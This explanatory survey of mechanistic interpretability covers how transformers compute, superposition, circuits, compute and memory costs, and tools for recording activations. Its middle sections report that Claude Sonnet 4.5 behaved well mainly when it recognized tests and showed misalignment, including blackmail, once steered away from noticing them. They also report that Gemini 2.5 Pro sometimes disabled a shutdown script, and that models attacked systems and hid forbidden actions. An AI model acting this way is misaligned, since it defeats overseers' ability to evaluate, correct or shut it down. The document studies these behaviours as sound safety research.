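# Mechanistic interpretability of large language models: methods, computing costs and funding

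## What researchers look for inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal numbers and the steps that produce its output. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which predict how a text continues and are used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its predictions are good, rather than writing the rules for prediction themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not. Testing a model from outside shows which answers it gives, but interpretability researchers want to know how it produces them.

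### One prompt from start to finish

Most current language models use the same basic design, the decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) includes GPT, Gemini and Claude among them. A prompt such as "Barack Obama spoke. Then Barack", for which the obvious next word is "Obama", takes much the same path through all these models.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Suppose each word here is one token and the full stop is another, which makes six. A table called the embedding matrix holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the model's vocabulary, so looking up the six tokens gives six vectors, one per position. Models also use information about word order, but they differ in how they add it.

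From here on each position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model then applies a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both compute something from the stream and add the result back in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write block *l* at position *i* as two additions:

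$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The sum in the first equation runs over the attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. It multiplies query and keys together to get a score for each position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

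$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key, often 64 or 128. The weights determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two are separable. At the final "Barack", for instance, a head might put nearly all its weight on the second position and add a vector that favours "Obama".

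The MLP works on each position alone. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each of them through a simple non-linear function *g* (one common choice replaces negative numbers by zero). The results are the neuron activations. Each neuron *u* then adds a fixed vector to the stream, in proportion to its activation:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u^{\text{out}}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_u^{\text{in}})$$

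So a neuron amounts to a pattern to detect and a contribution to make when the pattern turns up.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final position's vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Obama" should have one of the highest.

Because the stream is a running sum, the logit for "Obama" is also a sum of contributions from the original embedding, each head and each MLP. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, so the split is exact only with the scaling factor held constant.) One contribution goes straight from embedding to unembedding without passing through any layer, so it can reflect only which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". The model could therefore arrive at "Obama" in at least two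 ways, by relying on a general association between the two names or by copying the surname from earlier in the text, and nobody can tell which from the output.

The matrices are the model's weights, which stay the same for every text once training ends. The activations are all the values the model computes as it processes a text, and they differ for every text. For the six tokens of the toy prompt, a model with 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 numbers computes about 790,000 stream values, counting only the state after each block, and some 3.1 million neuron activations. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, says in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that recording a handful of neurons in a mouse can take five years, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes and then has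 to work out what to do with them.

### Present, used, and by what steps

Bau reduces the field to two questions: what information the activations contain, and what information the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues go further and emphasize how a model solves a whole class of problems, which means finding the steps it follows.

A model's stream can contain information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the rest of the model computes 3*a* + 0*b*. Anyone who records the stream can recover *b* exactly, and can train a classifier to predict it without error, but changing *b* doesn't change the output. This can easily happen in real models, because information that one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later part of the model has weights that pick it up.

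Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from a model's activations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, a result that reflects the probe more than the model.

Researchers can therefore show that information is present with only recorded activations and a sound comparison. To show that the model uses the information, they have to change the activation, run the rest of the model, and see whether the output changes. They need still more evidence to explain the steps the model takes. For example, if altering the activations at the word "Obama" changes the prediction at the end of the prompt, then the prediction depends on that earlier mention, but researchers still don't know which attention heads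 carried the name across or how they located it.

### Features, and why neurons are a poor guide to them

Researchers first need to choose units to study, and the neuron seems the natural choice. This sometimes works. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identifies neurons that each respond to curved edges of a particular orientation. The evidence for this is good. Images generated to activate such a neuron strongly showed curves, as did the photographs that activated it most. When the researchers rotated those photographs, the neuron's activation fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

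A feature is a property of the input or of the model's computation that corresponds to an identifiable pattern in the activations. A curve of a given orientation in an image is one example. The pattern can be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. In a well-known example from language, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", which suggests that a direction represents gender. Researchers acknowledge that this definition of a feature is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any.

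The residual stream has no neurons for researchers to start from. If the whole stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match, the model's outputs stay the same, so there is no reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean anything by itself. The MLP's non-linear function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each number separately, so Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the values that come after it.

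Even there, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether a subtle resemblance linked the three and concluded that none did. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to analyze, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. In large language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare, although researchers dispute how mixed the neurons are.

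Superposition is the leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. It is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

Three features, A, B and C, can share two dimensions without error if only one is active at a time. On a sheet of paper, each feature can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the same point, with the three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If only A is active, the activation is at the tip of arrow A. The reading for each feature is how far the activation extends along that feature's arrow, which is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

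Features interfere with each other when they are active together. If A and B are both active, their arrows add up and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are read at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out completely. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning seldom active. If each is active independently in one text in a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the texts with any of the three active has more than one active.

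Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce superposition on its own, with a network representing more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restore them. A linear network kept as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse and the network ended with a non-linear step, it kept more, and it arranged five equally important features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. The room for superposition grows quickly with size, because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Elhage and colleagues built these networks to make superposition easy to see, and they said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones.

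Some evidence comes from InceptionV1, a working network. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing two ideas that are easily confused. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features, while superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features along the diagonals, so that each neuron's value depends on both features even though the layer has enough dimensions for both. Researchers can therefore observe that a neuron is polysemantic, but superposition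 is only one possible explanation.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that carries out a particular behaviour. For example, the car detector and its inputs for wheels and windows form a circuit. The standard small example in language models is the induction head, which applies to the prompt about Obama.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each position, so the stream at the first "Obama" now includes something like "the previous token was Barack". At the end of the prompt, the later head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Obama" and copies the name into the prediction. The same pair of heads would continue any repeated sequence, even one of nonsense words. In their 2021 work on small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found that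 induction heads develop only with at least two attention layers, as expected if the later head needs the earlier one's output.

Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers call a result mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal path from input to output, and that induction heads don't meet this standard, because something must also identify the text as a repeating pattern and turn the copied token into a prediction. An explanation based on a circuit can still be tested and proved wrong, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change.

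### Where the field came from

Chris Olah started and named mechanistic interpretability. In 2018 he began trying to explain the neurons of a vision model in terms of their weights, and from March 2020 to April 2021 he and other researchers at OpenAI published the work as the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* beginning with *Zoom In*. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and were drawing growing scepticism. Members of the group moved to Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, and described their aim as reverse engineering, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers in natural language processing had been examining the insides of language models since at least 2016, mostly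 unnoticed by the newcomers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that probing is much older than the label now often applied to it. According to *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, a forum post, the label now covers any use of weights or activations to explain behaviour, and the original goal is called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

### Counting the computation

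A forward pass runs a text through the model once, from tokens to probabilities. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal number would change a chosen quantity, such as the logit for "Obama". Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Interpretability researchers also use them to estimate which activations matter without altering each one in turn.

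Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation. In a forward pass, nearly every parameter, or weight, is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A backward pass adds about 4, half for the gradients of the activations and half for the gradients of the weights, which brings training to about 6. A researcher who needs only the activation gradients can skip the weight gradients, so the two passes together take about 4. These estimates leave out the work of comparing positions with each other, which grows with the length of the text. For models that send each token through only some of their weights, the estimates use the number of parameters active per token.

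Almost all of this computation runs on graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU must hold the model's weights and current activations in its own memory, so memory often determines whether a model can run on a given machine. A backward pass needs more memory because the activations from the forward pass must stay available. Researchers budget in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour), and an idle GPU uses as much of the budget as a busy one.

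A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP per token for a forward pass and 48 billion for training. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, enough to run about 90 million tokens through the model or train it on 30 million. At that rate, training the model from scratch on a trillion tokens would take about 33,000 GPU-hours. A forward pass over 10 million tokens, a reasonable sample for many studies, would take about seven minutes, not counting the time to save the activations.

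## Choosing the question and the model to study

Most of a study's budget depends on the choice of question and model. A forward pass over 10 million tokens takes minutes of GPU time on a model with 8 billion parameters and about an hour on one with 70 billion, and the larger model's weights alone fill 140 GB of memory at two bytes per weight. The question affects the budget as much as the model does. Researchers may need only a few thousand short runs to test whether one internal state drives one behaviour, but to account for everything a model does, they would first have to train further networks on every layer.

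### Complete explanations and practical ones

The older aim of the field is to reverse-engineer a model completely. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still pursue this aim in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and they study the weights because the same weights apply to every text. According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, researchers with a complete account of a model could predict what it will do in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence.

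The pragmatic aim is to solve a stated safety problem with the simplest tool that works, even if most of the model remains unexplained. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved to this aim from the ambitious one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons. Recent models do things that earlier ones didn't, such as recognizing when they are being tested, which researchers can now study directly. The team was also disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so the computation behind an answer extends beyond one forward pass. The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations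 into features, and found that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

Nanda's team now starts from a goal that matters for future AI systems and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models where success would count as progress towards the goal. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe. Researchers may still explore without a task in mind, but they set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then must find a task that tests what they think they have learned.

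Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

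These reasons concern what safety work needs now, whereas much of Google DeepMind's case is based on disappointing results. Neither laboratory has called the ambitious aim worthless. Google DeepMind describes it as one bet among several and doesn't rule out success with more time and investment. However, Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead. Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their study of weights in August 2026, when the team's priorities were already shifting.

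One of several arguments for the ambitious aim, or against the pragmatic one, is that scientists can almost never foresee what a major breakthrough will be good for. A commenter named Richard makes this argument in the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by its practical benefits within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Richard's argument is a good reason for some researchers to work without stating a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that the breakthrough will come from reverse-engineering.

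*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that pragmatic researchers put in the extra effort of working with a model's internals, and then others judge their results against methods that don't require it. The post argues that the work that survives is therefore whatever scored well, whether or not it explained anything. Some people also think complete explanation may be easier than it looked, because the company Goodfire claims that most neurons in large models have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that interpretability researchers reacted less enthusiastically than people outside the field.

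How much explanation researchers need depends on the claim they want to make. To assure the public that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, they would need a nearly complete account of how it works. They need far less to explain why a model took a particular harmful action. In a companion post on research areas, Google DeepMind recommends narrower questions like this, because interpretability is good at providing qualitative insight but weak at giving complete or precise explanations.

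The ambitious aim also limits which models can be studied today. Turner and colleagues work with a one-layer transformer, and even its weights are hard to interpret. Because of superposition, two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. Turner and colleagues are trying to distinguish these accidental connections from the useful ones.

### A question with a measurable answer

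The pragmatic camp's favourite example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Anthropic could therefore no longer tell from the tests how it would treat real users.

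Lindsey's team used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. Nanda explains in the conference talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team found the vector by taking the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user". Google DeepMind reports that when the team subtracted this vector and repeated the tests, Sonnet 4.5 showed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%.

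The question is well posed because its two possible answers predict different results. Suppressing the recognition should raise the rate of misbehavior if Sonnet 4.5 behaves well only because it recognizes the test, and should leave the rate near zero if the model would behave well anyway. Answering the question also takes little computation. Computing the vector requires only two short prompts, so nearly all the computation goes into rerunning the tests.

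Subtracting a vector can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the 8% might have nothing to do with whether the model recognised the test. Google DeepMind considers ruling this out a core difficulty. It also reports that several vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested without leading it to blackmail anyone, one of the misaligned behaviours in question. The result therefore depends on the vector, and the 8% is more useful as evidence that the 0% was misleading than as an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Researchers also have to choose the vector by how well it suppresses recognition of the test, because the final figure would mean very little if they chose the one that produced the most misalignment.

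The example isn't entirely pragmatic, either. According to Google DeepMind, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks more useful for checking a result at the end than while he is looking for one.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without studying its activations. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there and so avoided methods that are expensive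 on a model of that size. This approach works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and Lindsey now worries that it may not.

### Open or closed, and how large

Researchers need to run a model themselves to record or change its activations. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, they can usually only vary the prompt and read the output, so researchers had to steer Sonnet 4.5 from inside Anthropic. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether techniques developed on open models apply to commercial models with unpublished designs, though some probably do.

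If researchers can't get access to a model with the property they want to study, such as a hidden goal, they can also train one to have it. Because they chose the property, they know the right answer when they test a method on this "model organism". Google DeepMind reports that researchers have used this approach to study evaluation awareness in open models. It holds projects on model organisms, and on very small models like GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't occur in the systems they care about.

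A small model is useful only if it shows the behaviour being studied. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether five open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plan a word before they write it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and a model needs some representation of "accountant" already to choose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen call this planning only if the representation causes the model to write both the later word and a context that fits it, such as "an".

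All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but "a" is the more common article, and the two smallest models wrote it every time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models often calculated correctly that one dog was left but didn't use that answer to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

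Hanna and Ameisen then looked inside the models with transcoders, networks that imitate a model's MLP layers using a few active features at a time. They found features for the planned word even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which did worse on the task. Multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely on prompts the models had got wrong, and setting them to zero made it less likely on prompts the models had got right. So the mid-sized models already contained an early form of the mechanism, which the researchers could not have found from the models' answers alone.

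Planning a line of verse seems to need a more capable model. Researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose "rabbit" as a rhyme in advance and write a line leading up to it. The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's study rhymed about 60% of its couplets, and they could often change the rhyme by steering the model at the end of the first line. But the line it wrote after steering didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the old line did. These models were probably too small to plan their verse, and someone who studied only them might wrongly conclude that language models don't plan verse.

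It therefore makes sense to test for the behaviour in models of several sizes first, which requires only their outputs, and then to study the smallest model that shows it reliably. Some findings from small models carry over to larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits for questions requiring several factual steps look similar in Gemma-2, with 2 billion parameters, and in the much larger Claude.

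The available tools may determine which model to study. Hanna and Ameisen studied only the Qwen-3 family because transcoders already existed for it but not for similarly capable models. With these transcoders, the experiments take around one day on a single H200 GPU with 140 GB of memory. A GPU with 40 GB also works but takes longer, and Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 TB of disk space.

### Training, architecture and length of answer

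A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat-tuned model is trained further to respond to users. Researchers need a chat-tuned model to study refusals or how a model treats its users. A base model is often enough for studying grammar or factual recall, and Hanna and Ameisen ran their tests on both kinds of model.

To study what further training changed, researchers need the model from both before and after it. Google DeepMind describes a project that compared a base model's predictions with those of a version trained to reason at length. The predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its work. The researchers then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that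 the base model could already reconsider its work but was bad at judging when to do so. Running both models at once roughly doubles the memory a study needs.

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative MLPs, or "experts", in each of many layers, and sends each token to only a few of them. One with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token needs about as much computation as a dense model of 3 billion, but as much memory as a dense model of 30 billion. Routing also complicates the analysis. A neuron may be inactive because the input it responds to was absent or because the token never reached its expert, and changing an early activation can send the token to different experts in later layers. The neurons may be manageable to analyse, since testingthewaters cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of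 neuron activations in such a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Still, a dense model is the simpler choice unless the question is about routing or the behaviour appears only in a mixture-of-experts model.

Long reasoning adds more work than any of these. Most methods explain a single forward pass, but a reasoning model runs one for each token it writes and picks each token partly at random. If researchers edit one sentence, everything after it may change. Google DeepMind describes an alternative: have the model continue 100 times from the start of a sentence and 100 times from its end, then compare how often it reaches the right answer. Each sentence ends where the next begins, so a chain of 50 sentences has 51 starting points and takes 5,100 continuations. At 1,000 tokens each, that is about 5 million generated tokens for one prompt. A question about a one-word answer may need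 only a few passes over the prompt, so researchers save a great deal of computation if they can reduce a long behaviour to one decisive token.

Another option that takes fairly little compute is a lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into words the model may be about to use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) demonstrate one on Qwen3.6-27B in *Circuits Updates*. The main kinds of question correspond to methods and model sizes roughly as follows.

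| Question | Method to start with | Typical model |
|---|---|---|
| Why did a deployed model do this? | Read its reasoning and vary the prompt | The deployed model itself, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Do the activations contain a given property? | Probe | The model to be monitored, or the smallest one that shows the behaviour |
| Does an internal state drive a behaviour? | Steering, or setting features to zero | The smallest model that shows the behaviour; for test recognition, Sonnet 4.5 |
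| Which concepts does a middle layer represent? | Lens | 27 billion parameters in the demonstration by Ayonrinde and Lindsey |
| Which steps lead to one particular word? | Transcoders and a graph of their features | 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as in Hanna and Ameisen |
| Which sentence of a long chain decides the answer? | Repeated continuations | The smallest reasoning model that solves the task |
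| What did further training change? | Compare the model before and after | Two versions of one model |
| What do all the weights do? | Analysis of the weights between features | One layer, as in Turner and colleagues |

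## Running a model so that its activations can be recorded

Probing, steering and circuit tracing all start from the same set-up. Researchers load a model's weights onto GPUs, run a batch of texts (a group that the GPUs process together) through the model and copy the activations they need before the program discards them. This takes more hardware than chatting with the same model, which requires only a browser because the provider runs the model on its own GPUs, shared among many users, and sends back text. Researchers need a copy of the model that they can interrupt and change in the middle of a forward pass, and memory to store activations that a chat service keeps for a fraction of a second.

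### How much memory a run takes

For a forward pass, the main items are the weights, the attention cache and the recorded activations:

$$\text{memory} \approx \underbrace{P\,b}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{2\,L\,k\,T\,b}_{\text{cache}} + \underbrace{L\,d\,T\,b}_{\text{residual stream}}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bytes per number (usually 2), *L* the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens in the batch, *d* the width of the residual stream and *k* the combined length of one token's keys in one layer. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Researchers who only run a fixed text through the model can switch the cache off.

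The table below shows the calculation for 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, with *k* set to 1,024 and typical layer counts and widths. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory and its newer B300 has 288 GB.

| Parameters | Weights | Cache | Stream, all layers | Total | H200s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (32 layers, width 4,096) | 16 GB | 2.1 GB | 4.3 GB | 22.4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion (80 layers, width 8,192) | 140 GB | 5.4 GB | 21.5 GB | 166.9 GB | 2 | 1 |
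| 1 trillion (60 layers, width 7,168) | 2,000 GB | 4.0 GB | 14.1 GB | 2,018 GB | 15 | 8 |

Servers usually hold eight GPUs, so 15 H200s take up two full servers. At one byte per weight, the trillion-parameter model would just fit on one. Models of this size are now available to outsiders. Most researchers load open models with Hugging Face's transformers library, which added the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Programs often also return the logits for every position, which adds about 4 GB to this batch for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

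Gradient methods need much more memory per token because the values kept for the backward pass include each block's queries, keys and several long vectors from the MLP. In a typical design, the model keeps roughly 20 numbers for every number in the residual stream. For the batch in the table, that is about 86 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model and 430 GB for the 70-billion one. Researchers can usually stay on the same GPUs by processing one text at a time, which divides these figures by 16. They can also store only the residual stream between blocks and recompute the other values during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass of computation.

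PyTorch, the software library that most of these tools are built on, keeps the values for a backward pass by default, so a script that only records activations can run out of memory by storing values it doesn't need. In scripts that do run a backward pass, the weight gradients take as much memory as the weights unless researchers freeze the weights.

A model that doesn't fit on one GPU also takes more engineering. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a slice of every large matrix, so the experiment's code has to work with the slices. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. More capable open models existed by then, so they suspect engineering was part of the reason. Some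 of those researchers may have chosen the smallest model that showed the behaviour they were studying.

### Hooks

A hook is a function that researchers attach to one part of a model, such as the MLP in layer 16. PyTorch calls the function each time that part runs and passes it the part's input or output. The function can save a copy or return different numbers for the rest of the model to use, so researchers can record or change activations without rewriting the model.

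Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A hook on the MLP in layer 16 sets three neurons to 10 at the last position, and the model then produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers must then remove the hook, or it will change every later run.

Hooks work well in ordinary PyTorch code but poorly in the serving engines that companies use to answer many users quickly, such as vLLM and SGLang. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, describe three optimizations that get in the way:

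- Continuous batching puts tokens from different users' requests into one long list and changes the list at every step. A hook would receive the whole list without knowing which rows belong to which text.
- With CUDA graphs, the engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without the main processor. A hook written in Python runs on the main processor, so the replay skips it.
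- FlashAttention computes attention in small tiles inside the GPU's fastest memory. The full table of attention weights never reaches main memory, so there is nothing to copy.

### Tools in 2026

TransformerLens is the oldest of the main research libraries. Until this year its developers rewrote every supported model design in their own code, so that an experiment written for one model would run on the others. Support for new models was often delayed, and any difference from the original code could introduce errors. The version released in April keeps Hugging Face's own code and attaches hooks with standard names (Larson 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). At release it supported 48 model designs and about 9,000 models, but it couldn't yet split a model across several GPUs through its own settings or load weights at reduced precision. These limits made it most convenient for models that fit on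 one GPU. Larson planned to add both features within about three months.

NNsight works with any PyTorch network, and researchers write the experiment as a short block of ordinary PyTorch code. The library turns the block into a graph of operations and runs it with the model, either locally or on a remote server. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, replacing activations in a batch of 32 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second with either NNsight or TransformerLens. Loading the model took 6 seconds with NNsight and 21 with TransformerLens, but the tests used the old version of TransformerLens, which converted the weights to its own format.

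Blum and colleagues consider both libraries too slow for production. They built OrigaMI into vLLM, so that the recorded GPU operations include the researcher's code, and wrote a version of FlashAttention that also saves attention weights above a chosen threshold. In their own tests on four models, the overhead was up to a hundred times lower than with existing tools. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a simpler plug-in that saves the residual stream at chosen layers for each prompt, or steers the model during generation. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a third system, which records activations and steers models of up to 70 billion parameters across several GPUs at normal speed. NNsight's developers had already run a pilot with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the paper's claim that such work on large models was effectively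 impossible before is overstated.

The speed of serving engines matters a great deal when the model has to generate text, as in the experiments that continue a long chain of reasoning thousands of times, but little when a study only runs a fixed set of texts through the model. A sensible compromise is to generate the texts with an unmodified serving engine and then run them once through TransformerLens or NNsight to record the activations. This doesn't work for steering, which has to happen during generation.

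### Storing activations or computing them again

In a model with a stream of 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each, one token's activations take 16 KB per layer. A billion tokens take about 16 TB per layer, or 1,300 TB over 80 layers. Few studies need that much. A researcher who wants only the last token of 10,000 prompts stores 13 GB for all 80 layers, which fits on a laptop.

Sparse autoencoders are the main exception, because training them takes billions of activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained the first Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They recorded activations at three places in every layer of the two smaller models and stored each number in 4 bytes. The activations for eight billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 110 TB. Those for all the places in both models took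 up about 19 PB, and the researchers saved about 22 PB in total. Using 2 bytes per number would have halved the storage.

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 PB of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the original. According to the technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the team again recorded activations at three places in every layer and also trained transcoders on every layer. For the chat-tuned models, they recorded activations from the models' own replies to real users' prompts.

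Lieberum and colleagues stored activations because they wanted to train many autoencoders on the same data with different settings. By their calculations, keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They expect this to hold generally, but it depends heavily on the price of a terabyte, and a researcher who rents everything may find the opposite. For a billion tokens and a model of 8 billion parameters, recomputing takes about 11 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, and storing one layer takes 8.2 TB. If a terabyte costs $20 a month and a GPU-hour $2.50, a month of storage costs $164 and recomputing costs about $28. Storage would then save money only if the researcher reused the activations more than about six times that month. Storage becomes less competitive as more layers are needed, because one forward pass produces the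 activations for all of them.

Disks also have to be fast enough to keep up with training. Lieberum and colleagues could process 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds while training one large autoencoder. At 14 KB per activation, training on 8 billion tokens at that speed requires reading about 1.3 GB per second for a full day. They therefore let several training runs share each read. Without fast disks, or when researchers already know which settings they want, it makes more sense to compute the activations as needed and discard them. Some training software works only this way. It needs no storage for activations, but researchers must run the model again for each new setting.

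### Running large models through NDIF

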